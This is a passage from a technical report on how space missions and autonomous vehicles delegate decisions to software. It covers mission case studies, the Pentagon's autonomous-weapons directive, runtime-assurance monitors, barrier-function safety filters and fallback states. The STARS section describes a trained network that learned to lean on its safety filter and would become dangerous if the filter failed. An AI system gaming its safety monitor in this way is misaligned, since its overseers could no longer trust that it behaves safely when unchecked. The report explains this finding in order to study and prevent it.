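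Losing contact should restrict some functions more than others. The satellite should keep charging its battery and pointing its antenna for as long as it is out of contact. Its permission to send alerts should end sooner, because the operators may have learned of a new gas flare that is missing from the onboard list.

*Orbit-AWARE* (2026), a design for satellites that filter their own images, shows how an envelope can separate reversible actions from irreversible ones. When the filter's reliability is in doubt, the satellite applies reversible safeguards that preserve the evidence and starts an AI agent to investigate. The agent can only propose actions. Fixed policies determine whether the satellite commits resources, permanently discards data or activates a new model.

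In the same design, only people on the ground may change the filter. They label the data, adapt the model and sign the new version. The satellite may discard images again only after that version passes validation. A similar rule would suit the wildfire satellite. Its software could tighten a limit on its own, for example by raising the alert threshold after a sensor fault, but only operators could loosen one.

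An expiry date forces someone to review the limits on what the satellite may decide alone. Without one, limits that operators wrote for the dry season would still apply in the wet season, when real fires are rarer and a larger share of detections may be false. When a permission expires, the satellite returns to its schedule.

### Three early missions

NASA's Remote Agent was the first AI software to run a spacecraft. It controlled Deep Space 1, a technology test probe, during an experiment spread over five days in May 1999. Operators sent it goals, such as periods of engine thrust and images for navigation. One program built a schedule to meet the goals and a second carried it out. A third compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft and looked for the most likely explanation of any mismatch. These estimated likelihoods affected which repair the software chose, but it had no threshold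 below which it deferred to a person.

Remote Agent's envelope allowed a wide range of actions for a limited time. The software could fire the ion engine, but only during the experiment, and operators could stop it from the ground. On the second day it failed to turn the engine off as planned, because two of its processes were each waiting for the other. The team ended that run and finished the tests in a shorter one on 21 May. The time limit was useful because it did not depend on anyone foreseeing this bug. The software also dealt with three simulated faults: a failed electronics unit, a sensor giving false readings and a thruster stuck off.

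The Autonomous Sciencecraft software had a narrower job and ran for much longer, flying on NASA's Earth-observing satellite EO-1 from 2003 until the mission ended in 2017. It searched new images for volcanic heat, floods, ice and cloud, and could replace a scheduled image with a second look at an event on a later pass. In May 2004 it detected heat at Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, and EO-1 photographed the volcano again. Scientists chose which events to look for and the rules for detecting them, such as how many hot pixels should trigger a response. A pixel count measures how much evidence an image contains but is not a probability, so engineers could count false triggers but could not check calibration.

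AEGIS, software that NASA has used on several Mars rovers, chooses rocks for closer study. Since 2016 it has aimed the Curiosity rover's laser, which vaporises a tiny spot of rock so that an instrument can analyse the light. Scientists describe the kind of target they want, for example by brightness or size. The software then finds rocks in a camera image, ranks them by how well they match, and measures the best one without waiting for instructions from Earth. Brown (2026), in *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix*, puts the accuracy of this kind of targeting at 93 per cent.

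That figure measures how well the software finds the kind of rock scientists requested, not whether they requested the right kind, which remained their decision. The ranking is also relative, so the best match in a poor scene may still be a poor target unless scientists also set a minimum standard.

### Ninety seconds over CogniSAT-6

EO-1 had to wait for a later pass to take a second look, but Dynamic Targeting, developed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), chooses what to photograph within a single pass. Its first flight test was in July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) reports that the whole process took less than 90 seconds with no human involvement. The aim was to avoid photographing clouds, which can block an optical instrument's view up to two-thirds of the time.

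Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, set out the procedure before the flight:

1. The satellite tilts its only camera forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs the ground about 500 kilometres ahead.
2. A neural network marks the clouds in the image while the satellite begins to tilt back.
3. The software calculates how much cloud lies at each position from left to right across the path.
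4. It finds the strip with the least cloud and looks up the matching sideways angle in a table that people computed on the ground.
5. The satellite turns to that angle and photographs the strip as it passes over.

From an altitude of 500 kilometres, a forward tilt of 40 degrees gives 60 seconds between the two images, 45 degrees gives 74 seconds and 50 degrees gives 90. A steeper tilt gives more time but a more distorted view. The Earth's rotation also carries the ground eastwards during the wait, by about 42 kilometres in 90 seconds at the equator, so a satellite that looked straight ahead would photograph a different place from the one it had examined.

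The table of angles set many of the limits that an envelope would. Even if the network misjudged the clouds, the satellite could turn only to angles calculated in advance. The ground team also chose when and where each test would run. An error would usually mean losing one image.

Confidence played almost no part. The software compared strips with one another and chose the clearest, so under a fully overcast sky it would have chosen the least bad strip. JPL also describes a version that cancels the image when the scene ahead is cloudy, which needs a cut-off for how much cloud is too much. That cut-off applies to the amount of cloud, not to the chance that the network has identified the clouds correctly, so a network that mistook snow for cloud could cancel an image of a clear scene.

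CogniSAT-6 used onboard AI to look ahead, judge what was worth imaging and re-point itself without a person. It did this with one camera that its designers had not built for the purpose. Ubotica, the Irish company that supplied the AI payload, calls it the first Earth-observing satellite to do this. The achievement is somewhat narrower than that, since Chien and colleagues list earlier work on the Japanese satellite GOSAT-2, which uses a camera that looks ahead to steer another instrument away from clouds. By the end of August 2025, CogniSAT-6 had flown eight tests, enough to show that the timing works but too few to measure how often the satellite chooses correctly.

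### Perseverance's drives in December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes on Mars planned by Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose AI model running on Earth. People checked the planning they had delegated to Claude and set limits on the navigation they had delegated to separate software on the rover.

Rover drivers normally plan each route by hand, as JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains. They study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, a signal takes about twenty minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so the two-and-a-half-hour drive on 10 December would have left time for at most three exchanges with Earth. A mistake can also be permanent.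 In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out.

The work went through these stages:

1. JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from their years of driving the rover.
2. Claude analysed images taken from orbit, along with data on the slope of the ground, and identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own plan and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had developed for earlier Mars rovers.
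4. Engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions and possible hazards.
5. Rover drivers reviewed the route, made small changes and sent the plan to Mars.
6. The rover drove from waypoint to waypoint, and its own software steered around obstacles along the way.

Perseverance covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 on the second.

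JPL's article describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners", but the other accounts show that people did contribute to it. Anthropic reports that drivers changed the route through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. They could see the ripples more clearly in ground-level pictures that Claude had not received. A map of the second drive in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* also marks an opening stretch that the drivers had set themselves, using the rover's own images of the surface ahead. So people took over where they had better information, in line with the earlier formula for asking. Their review also made up for the simulation's inability to reveal hazards missing from its terrain model.

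On Mars, the rover's self-driving software could choose routes only inside mapped areas that NASA calls keep-in zones. Within a zone, the rover could go around a rock without approval, but it could not leave, however promising the ground outside looked. This limit is easy to check because it depends only on the rover's position, though an error in the estimated position could leave the rover outside the zone while the check places it inside.

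None of the three accounts mentions a confidence score for the plan. Claude's criticism of its own work may have improved the route, but the decision to send it was based on the simulation and the drivers' review. This was probably right, because AI agents have been poor at predicting their own success on programming tasks. There was also time for these checks, because the rover was in no danger while people on Earth examined the plan.

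According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that this method will halve route-planning time. That is a forecast, and two drives are weak evidence of reliability. Even if each drive had a 78 per cent chance of failure, two in a row would succeed about one time in 20. Drivers' corrections are better evidence. If JPL recorded every change and the reason for it, each route would provide many observations instead of one, and JPL could see which kinds of terrain still need a person.

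### Flights in 2026

On 16 April 2026, Loft Orbital's satellite YAM-9 ran a model that handles both images and text. *NAVI-Orbital* (Delfa Victoria and colleagues, 2026) presents the software, which uses Google's Gemma 3 to classify each scene, describe it in words and answer operators' questions about it. In ground tests, it classified 88.16 per cent of 7,960 images correctly, making about 940 errors. The model had no extra training for YAM-9's camera. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) reported only two live captures in orbit.

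The demonstration delegated the reading of images to the software, but not pointing, alerts or control of the spacecraft. By the definitions at the start of this report, it was a test of onboard AI more than of autonomy. The published results include accuracy but no confidence score. The missing score matters little while people read the descriptions, but it would matter if the software used its own labels to decide which images to discard.

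YAM-9 also raises a new question about who may change the limits. Operators used to need new command sequences, more software checks and a new program to make a satellite look for something different. With NAVI-Orbital they edit a prompt in plain English. Nield quotes the researchers' view that this lets more people write tasks. But a prompt can change a satellite's behaviour as much as new code can, so an envelope that requires two people to approve new code should probably require the same for prompts that affect anything beyond labelling.

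In August, the US defence company Shield AI (2026) let its Hivemind software issue commands to a satellite belonging to NOVI Space. Hivemind balanced imaging tasks, pointing, battery charge and spacecraft health across six satellites, five of them simulated. SAFE, a separate product from the company Sedaro, had to approve each command. In 24 hours the real satellite executed 189 approved commands, or one every seven to eight minutes. In another experiment, SAFE and Sedaro's onboard simulators raised the rate at which the satellite started contacts over the Iridium network by 8 percentage points.

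People would struggle to approve commands at that rate through brief ground contacts, so a software check makes sense. But the announcement does not give the number of commands SAFE rejected, so the 189 approvals cannot show how strict it was. SAFE would have rejected only one command if Hivemind proposed 190, but 811 if it proposed 1,000, which would mean Hivemind was not ready to fly without the check. Shield AI also reports no confidence scores.

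The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) reported in July that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a small satellite within a single orbit, without human intervention. Engineers had trained the network by trial and error in simulation. Controlling orientation is a more basic function than choosing a photograph, and delegating it is riskier because a satellite that points the wrong way for long can lose power or contact.

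The flight carried a watchdog, which checked for situations that engineers had not verified, and guardrails, which checked whether the satellite was nearing a safety boundary. Both ran in shadow mode, so they recorded what they would have done but could not intervene. The watchdog's detection of unfamiliar situations is the closest thing to a confidence check in any of these 2026 flights. Shadow mode lets engineers count false alarms before they give a monitor any control, but the network flew without that protection during the test.

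Ubotica has moved from choosing where to point within a single pass to scheduling observations. SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) announced a demonstration in November. InternetUA's *Ірландія випробує супутники на базі штучного інтелекту для моніторингу морських загроз* (2026) reports that Ireland presented a pilot project with the company later that month. The system predicts ships' movements and helps check on those that stop transmitting their position. Each observation can help determine where satellites point next. The Irish Defence Forces still decide what to do with the information.

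In FAME, a related project with JPL, satellites will re-task one another. Ubotica expected to begin with six spacecraft in summer 2026, with no analyst between the first detection and the response. Such a network needs limits for the group as well as for each member. A false detection by one satellite could use up an image on each of the other five, even if every satellite stayed within its own budget.

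### Do missions delegate the cheap decisions first?

The camera and laser missions suggest that engineers first delegate decisions whose errors do little harm and can be undone. To test this, the table compares the likely harm from an error with what is lost by leaving the decision to people.

| Mission | What software decided | Likely cost of an error | Cost of leaving it to people |
|---|---|---|---|
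| Remote Agent, 1999 | Schedule, engine use and repairs | Lost thrust time; at worst, the probe | Low during a test |
| EO-1, 2003–2017 | Which event to photograph again | One image | A missed event |
| AEGIS on Curiosity, since 2016 | Which rock to measure | One measurement | A wait for the next plan from Earth |
| CogniSAT-6, 2025 | Which strip to photograph | One image | No choice possible within the pass |
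| Perseverance, 2025 | The path inside each zone | A delay; at worst, a stuck rover | Much shorter drives |
| YAM-9, 2026 | Labels and descriptions | A wrong label | Slower answers |
| NOVI satellite, 2026 | Imaging, pointing and charging | Lost images or a low battery | More staff and slower changes |
| AFRL's satellite, 2026 | Orientation | Lost power or contact | Low, since ordinary control software exists |

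Most of these cases are better described as low-stakes than as reversible. The laser leaves a permanent mark on the rock, and nobody can retake a photograph of a moment that has passed. Engineers accept both because the loss is small.

The missions' chronological order does not fit the pattern well. Remote Agent came first and had some of the widest authority of any mission in the table. The AFRL flight gave a neural network control of a critical function, although conventional software could have done the job. Both were short experiments to learn what the software could do. Keeping them short seems to have substituted for limiting the harm a single error could do.

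Engineers have long delegated some of the most dangerous decisions in space to the spacecraft themselves. A Mars lander descends through the atmosphere in about seven minutes, too little time for help from Earth. The Hakuto-R lander had to choose between two altitude readings by itself, and the wrong choice destroyed it. Spacecraft also enter safe mode without permission, because they might run out of power while waiting for it.

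The record therefore fits the earlier formula better than it fits a simple rule of delegating only when errors would do little harm. Engineers delegate a decision to the system when acting alone has a lower expected loss than waiting. For optional decisions, such as whether to take a better photograph, waiting does little harm, so engineers delegate only if errors would also do little harm. They delegate urgent decisions even if an error would be fatal, and rely on testing and simple rules instead.

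Most accounts of these flights come from the organisations that built or flew the systems, so the evidence is biased. A company is more likely to announce 189 successful commands than a battery its software drained. The accounts are good evidence of what engineers chose to delegate, but weaker evidence of how well the delegation worked.

Missions have made little use of the methods in the earlier sections. None of the accounts of the flights in the table describes a system that asks a person when a calibrated confidence score falls below a threshold. MEDOS, the event detector described earlier, could not ask either. The missions relied on limits on actions, places and time, and on most of them no operator could have answered in time.

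### Weapons and directive 3000.09

This arrangement is hardest to apply to military systems, because an error can kill people or start a war, while a delay can mean losing the satellite, ship or base that the system protects. The main US policy is the Pentagon's directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

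The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise that judgement by choosing the area, the period and the type of target, and leave the individual engagements to the machine. In this report's terms, the directive allows control by envelope as well as by command.

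The directive also contains parts of an envelope. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator before continuing. A weapon that has lost its link can't get that input, so it must stop. This fallback is sensible for an attack but could be disastrous for a defence against incoming missiles.

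The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some, including weapons that operators supervise and that defend a base or a ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. For these weapons, supervision and a narrow defensive task replace the extra review. The exemption reverses the pattern of the camera missions by relaxing the procedure where waiting is most dangerous, even though an error could destroy a friendly aircraft.

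### An authority structure for satellites

The directive covers weapons, so it does not settle what an unarmed satellite may do when another spacecraft approaches. A 2026 article in The Space Review argues that US military space doctrine does not settle this either. It describes an early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit that has seconds to dodge an approaching threat or use a defensive countermeasure. According to the article, the Space Force's main doctrine document, issued in April 2025, defines orbital warfare but does not specify who holds authority over an autonomous act, or who is accountable for one that causes a diplomatic crisis.

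Nearly all the delay at that distance comes from people, who also need approval from their superiors, so the "massive light-time delay" the article cites is a weak reason for onboard authority. The military could shorten some of the human delay by authorizing a duty officer in advance. Jamming is a stronger reason, because changing procedures doesn't help when the link is down.

The proposed remedy has three steps. First, the Space Force would set out in its doctrine the thresholds beyond which a system may decide independently and who is responsible for errors. The command that designs its future forces would then build those limits, including hardware locks, into the vehicles. The third step is the audit record mentioned earlier, which would have to be tamper-proof. According to the article, this work should start early because autonomous manoeuvres are expected to move from tests to real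 missions by 2027 and limits are hard to add to a finished satellite.

These steps assign responsibility, but the article proposes no thresholds. A rough calculation shows why dodging and shooting need different ones. Suppose the harm from an unnecessary dodge is 1, from losing the satellite 1,000, and from destroying a harmless spacecraft 10,000, because that could start a conflict. Let p be the chance that the approaching craft is attacking. Assume that a dodge works nine times in ten and a shot always works.

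Doing nothing has an expected loss of 1,000p, and dodging has an expected loss of 1 + 100p, so the satellite should dodge once p exceeds 1 in 900. Shooting has an expected loss of 10,000 × (1 − p), which is lower than that of dodging only when p is above 0.99. If the satellite can't dodge, it should shoot rather than do nothing once p exceeds 0.91.

An opponent could exploit both numbers. A threshold of 1 in 900 means almost any close approach triggers a dodge, so repeated approaches could use up the satellite's fuel. The same calculation would then make the satellite more likely to shoot, even though the opponent had only flown past. A written envelope can prevent this by setting a fuel budget for dodging and leaving the decision to shoot to a named commander, however little fuel is left. A jammed satellite with an empty tank might then be lost. Military and political leaders have to decide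 whether to accept that risk, and they can do so long before any spacecraft approaches.

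## Enforcing limits and falling back safely

A written limit works only if a component on board enforces it. Engineers usually enforce limits with runtime assurance. A complex controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action, and a monitor checks whether the machine could still reach a safe state after taking it. If not, a simple backup controller takes over. This works even if the complex controller is too complicated to verify, because safety depends on the monitor, the backup and their sensors.

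*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the complex controller was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 5,200 metres to below 2,400 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio. Its ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 900 metres above the ground.

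### How long the monitor can wait

A monitor must act early enough to prevent an accident, but not so early that it interrupts useful work. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 10 metres per second. It takes 0.3 seconds to sense the wall, compute a response and start braking, and it travels 3 metres in that time. Braking at 5 m/s² then needs another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres, so the drone needs 13 metres to stop. If its position estimate can be wrong by up to 2 metres, the monitor must act when the measured distance is 15 metres.

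In general, for speed v, delay t, braking rate a and position error e, the monitor must act at a distance of

vt + v²/2a + e.

| Speed | Delay | Braking | Position error | Monitor acts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.5 m | 2.5 m | 2 m | 6 m |
| 10 m/s | 3 m | 10 m | 2 m | 15 m |
| 15 m/s | 4.5 m | 22.5 m | 2 m | 29 m |
| 20 m/s | 6 m | 40 m | 2 m | 48 m |

The delay has to include the age of the measurement. If the drone's camera image is already 0.2 seconds old when the 0.3 seconds begin, the monitor must act at 17 metres. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) similarly say that when a spacecraft approaches a target, the software must project the uncertainty in the target's position forward to the moment of action.

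The monitor therefore enforces a stricter limit than the one the operators wrote. Hobbs and colleagues call a state safe only if the machine can keep to its limits from then on. They give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall but can no longer avoid a collision.

The monitor also has to predict where the drone will be at the next check, because it checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.2 seconds and the drone is 17 metres from the wall. If the complex controller proposes to hold 10 m/s, the drone would be 15 metres away at the next check and could still stop, so the monitor allows it. If the controller proposes to accelerate at 5 m/s², the drone would be 14.9 metres away at 11 m/s and would need 17.4 metres to stop. The monitor therefore rejects the command and hands control to the backup, which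 brakes.

### Switching to a backup

This arrangement of a complex controller, a monitor and a backup is called the Simplex architecture. Engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating control software while it runs, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The backup can be much less capable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup and main controller need not do the same job. A drone's neural network might find a route through a forest while its backup can only brake.

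For the drone, engineers can calculate the boundary of safe states in advance and store it as a formula. That becomes very hard for a machine with many joints or complicated motion. Its monitor can instead simulate the backup from the predicted next state. It allows the proposed action if the simulated machine stays within its limits and ends in a state it can safely maintain, such as being at rest. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so it might end up circling over open ground. The simulation adapts easily to a changed environment, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

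Simulation also allows the use of an unverified backup. If the monitor has checked one complete path to safety, the machine can store that path while the backup searches for a better one. If the search fails, the machine follows the stored path.

Designers must also decide when the complex controller gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may head straight back toward the same hazard, and control may switch back and forth many times a second. The backup can instead keep control until a separate condition is met, such as a full stop or an operator's approval. Auto GCAS returns control once the jet is clear of the ground.

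False alarms can make people switch a monitor off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers ranked their requirements accordingly: first do no harm, then do not interfere with the pilot, then prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that the system could intervene without annoying pilots if less than 1.5 seconds remained. At 740 kilometres an hour, a jet covers about 300 metres in that time.

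### Changing a command as little as possible

A switch replaces the whole command, so the drone flies at full speed until it brakes as hard as it can. A safety filter instead changes the command only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define as follows. Let h be a number that is positive when the machine is safely inside its limits and zero at the boundary. Then h is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available command satisfies

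dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is a function that rises with h and is zero when h is zero. h can fall quickly far from the boundary but only slowly near it, and it cannot fall at the boundary, so the machine never crosses. At each step, the filter chooses the command closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the inequality.

For the drone, let D be the measured distance to the wall. Subtract the braking distance and a fixed 5 metres for delay and position error, which gives h = D − 5 − v²/10. If the drone accelerates towards the wall at u, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/5). With α(h) = h, measured in metres per second, the inequality becomes

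u ≤ 5(h/v − 1).

The table shows the result at 10 m/s. A negative number means that the drone must brake at least that hard.

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 15 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 25 m | 10 | 0 |
| 20 m | 5 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 15 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the neural network outputs a command to hold speed at 20 metres, the filter makes the drone brake at 2.5 m/s² instead. The filter intervenes earlier but more gently than a Simplex monitor, which would not act until 15 metres. Choosing α(h) = 2h would let the drone hold its speed until 20 metres, but it would have to brake more sharply later.

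Ames and colleagues add that if noise or a modelling error pushes the machine outside its limits, satisfying the inequality brings it back. But the drone has no command strong enough to satisfy the inequality there. If a gust carries it to 14 metres at 10 m/s, h is −1, and full braking can only keep h from falling further, so the drone uses up a metre of its margin.

A filter can combine many limits in one calculation, while a switch generally handles one or a few. But the filter needs more computing power because it solves a small optimisation problem at every step. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends Simplex for devices with little computing power. It also favours Simplex because filters can chatter, meaning that their commands fluctuate rapidly. Hobbs and colleagues instead associate chatter with switching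 and describe filters as smooth. Engineers should probably test for chatter in both designs.

### What the guarantee rests on

The mathematical proof shows that a model of the drone stays safe. It applies to the real drone only if the model describes the drone's motion accurately, outside disturbances and sensor errors stay within the assumed bounds, and the backup works.

An error in the model can use up the margin quickly. If a worn motor cuts the drone's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², it needs 15.5 metres to stop instead of 13. A monitor that acts 15 metres from the wall then lets the drone hit it at 2 m/s, even if the position estimate is perfect. If the wall is also 2 metres closer than measured, the drone hits it at 4.5 m/s.

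Larger disturbances weaken the guarantee in a similar way. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a somewhat wider boundary than the intended one. Engineers can allow for this by setting the intended boundary further from the wall, but only if they know how large the disturbances can be.

The backup must work in every state in which the monitor might activate it, which is difficult when limits conflict. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) includes a simulation in which a filter failed and the satellite broke its limits on pointing direction, communication with the ground and battery charge. Several satellites can also interfere with one another. In the simulations of *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*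 (2023), a central filter for the whole group never failed, but separate filters on each satellite sometimes did. A central filter needs a working link to every satellite, which an edge system may not have.

Having more than one safe state to return to can help. In *SafeSpace* (2026), a simulated satellite had to follow a moving target direction without pointing too far from a central axis. It managed both with five possible safe states, but not with one.

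### Limits that depend on perception

Correct sensing is the hardest assumption to justify when the monitor relies on a neural network. Suppose the drone measures distance with a network that misses a power line once in 1,000 approaches. The monitor can enforce the distance limit only for obstacles the network detects, so even with a flawless monitor and backup, the drone would hit a power line once in 1,000 approaches.

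Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this a general problem, because a monitor on a self-driving car can rarely detect other vehicles without machine learning. They do not think testing alone can justify high confidence. Engineers would need about three million independent tests without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a network fails less than once in a million uses.

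Their remedies include adding different kinds of sensors and software. Suppose a camera misses one power line in 1,000 and a radar misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, the two together miss one in 100,000. If both miss the same thin wires, the combined rate could still be one in 1,000. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that faults in learned components are often correlated, so it pairs the network with a different, verifiable method of perception.

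Some limits can be enforced without a neural network. For example, a satellite that must not point its camera at the Sun can calculate the Sun's direction from the date and its orbit, and measure its own orientation from the stars. Errors are still possible, but the satellite doesn't depend on a network to recognise the Sun. Where possible, engineers should therefore define limits using quantities that simple sensors can measure, as NASA did when it kept the Perseverance rover inside mapped zones.

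### The STARS satellite programme

The US Air Force Research Laboratory applied these methods to satellites in a three-year programme called Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space, or STARS. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's main task, in which one or more satellites fly around another to inspect it. A neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, proposes thrusts and turns, and a runtime assurance system checks them before the satellite acts.

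The limits include collisions, speed near the other satellite, pointing at the Sun, temperature, battery charge and fuel. The report gives the total as 14 but lists 11. A filter enforces most of them together. Limits that do not fit a barrier function, such as the total fuel a satellite may use, require switching to a backup. One possible backup is a fuel-free elliptical path around the other satellite, so a satellite with an empty tank would not drift into a collision.

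The calculations ran fast enough on small processors. The neural networks and most of the filter designs took well under 2 milliseconds at their slowest, and the satellite needs a new command only every 100 milliseconds. The tests covered commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, but not the slower, fully radiation-hardened ones that many long missions carry.

STARS also found that when a network trained behind a filter lost no reward for the filter's interventions, it learned to rely on them instead of behaving safely by itself. Such a network could perform well in every test and become dangerous if the filter failed. Engineers can check for this dependence by running the network in simulation without the filter, and can reduce it by penalizing each intervention during training.

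A neural network that grew out of this research later controlled the pointing of a small satellite in orbit. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, report that the network had to keep the satellite pointed within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the Sun came too close to the target, and the network correctly gave up the target to avoid the Sun.

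A watchdog that monitors the network's internal activity had predicted a decline in its performance starting at about 900 seconds. That is a useful early warning, but a rule that replaced the network whenever its predicted performance fell would have removed it just before it acted correctly. The network kept to the limit during the flight, but the paper leaves the performance of the runtime assurance system to later work, so the flight doesn't show that a monitor could have enforced the limit.

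### A laser, a ring and a joystick

A ground test at the Georgia Institute of Technology gives better evidence of enforcement, because a person tried to break the limit. In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) mounted a laser and 12 gas thrusters on a platform that floats on air and turns with almost no friction. The operator used a joystick to try to point the laser into a ring about 5.5 metres away. The monitor had to keep the laser at least 5 degrees from the forbidden direction.

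Ten times a second, the monitor did the following:

1. It assumed that the operator would hold the joystick still for 0.6 seconds and calculated a range of orientations and turning rates that the platform could reach, allowing for disturbances.
2. It calculated how that range would change over the next 15 seconds if the backup controller took over.
3. It passed on the operator's command if the whole range stayed outside the forbidden cone and ended in a region that engineers had already proved safe. Otherwise it applied the backup.

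This required 156 range calculations, which took about one millisecond in total. The laser never entered the forbidden cone, and the operator had full control whenever the monitor was inactive.

The guarantee assumed disturbances of no more than 0.02 newton-metres about each axis, or 4 per cent of the thrusters' limit on the two weaker axes. The platform also used 12 motion-capture cameras, which a satellite would not have. An earlier paper, *Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2021), presents a monitor that allows for uncertain measurements, but demonstrates it only in numerical examples. The ground test is good evidence that the method works on real hardware with one limit and accurate sensors.

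### Choosing a fallback

The backup keeps the machine safe for the next few seconds. If the problem lasts, the machine needs a fallback it can maintain for much longer, and the right one depends on what the machine can do without help.

| Fallback | What the machine does | What it still needs | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft safe mode | Turns its solar panels to the Sun and tries to contact the ground | Power, control of its orientation and time | During a manoeuvre that it cannot repeat |
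| A car's minimal risk condition | Stops in its lane or at the roadside | Brakes, and steering if it pulls over | When something is under or beside the car |
| Hovering | Holds its position in the air | Battery charge and a position estimate | In strong wind or with a low battery |
| Returning home | Flies back to where it took off | Battery charge, navigation and a clear route | When the wind rises or a ship has carried "home" away |

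Safe mode is a simple form of runtime assurance, as the STARS report notes. It usually gives people time to find the fault, but it also stops the mission. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines a car's minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The name is slightly misleading, because stopping reduces risk only if the car is in a suitable place.

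A drone should check in advance that it can complete its fallback. Suppose it is 3 kilometres from home, flies at 10 m/s and has enough charge for 400 seconds. In still air it gets home in 300 seconds. Against a wind of 4 m/s it advances at only 6 m/s, needs 500 seconds and comes down 600 metres short. The monitor should treat the charge needed to get home like the distance needed to stop, and turn the drone back while it still has enough charge to return against the strongest wind in its envelope.

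### When stopping loses the mission

A spacecraft arriving at a planet must fire its engine to slow down, or it will fly past. If it enters safe mode during that burn, the engine stops, and the spacecraft will be far past the planet before anyone on Earth can help.

Japan's Akatsuki probe reached Venus in December 2010 and began a burn that should have lasted about 12 minutes. A blocked valve disrupted the propellant flow, and the probe began to swing out of position. Its software stopped the engine after less than three minutes. The probe went into safe mode and flew past Venus. It circled the Sun for five years before its small thrusters put it into orbit around the planet in December 2015.

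Stopping may have been the right choice in that case, because the engine was failing and a longer burn might have destroyed the probe. Suppose reaching orbit at once is worth 100, a second attempt years later is worth 30 on average, and a failed burn destroys the craft. The software should continue if the burn has more than a 30 per cent chance of success. If no second attempt is possible, it should continue however small the chance.

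For this reason, engineers often disable most of the responses that would stop such a burn and prepare a second computer to resume it. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues distinguish a backup that only prevents a particular accident from one that can also finish the mission with a simpler method. Orbit insertion needs the second kind to complete the burn, after which safe mode becomes available again.

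### The Cruise crash of October 2023

For a car, the manoeuvre that leads to the fallback can be dangerous. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, as its software required after some collisions, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

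An investigation commissioned by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side collision. Leaving the traffic lane would have been sensible after a light side impact. The software had also lost track of the woman, although a camera still showed her legs. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

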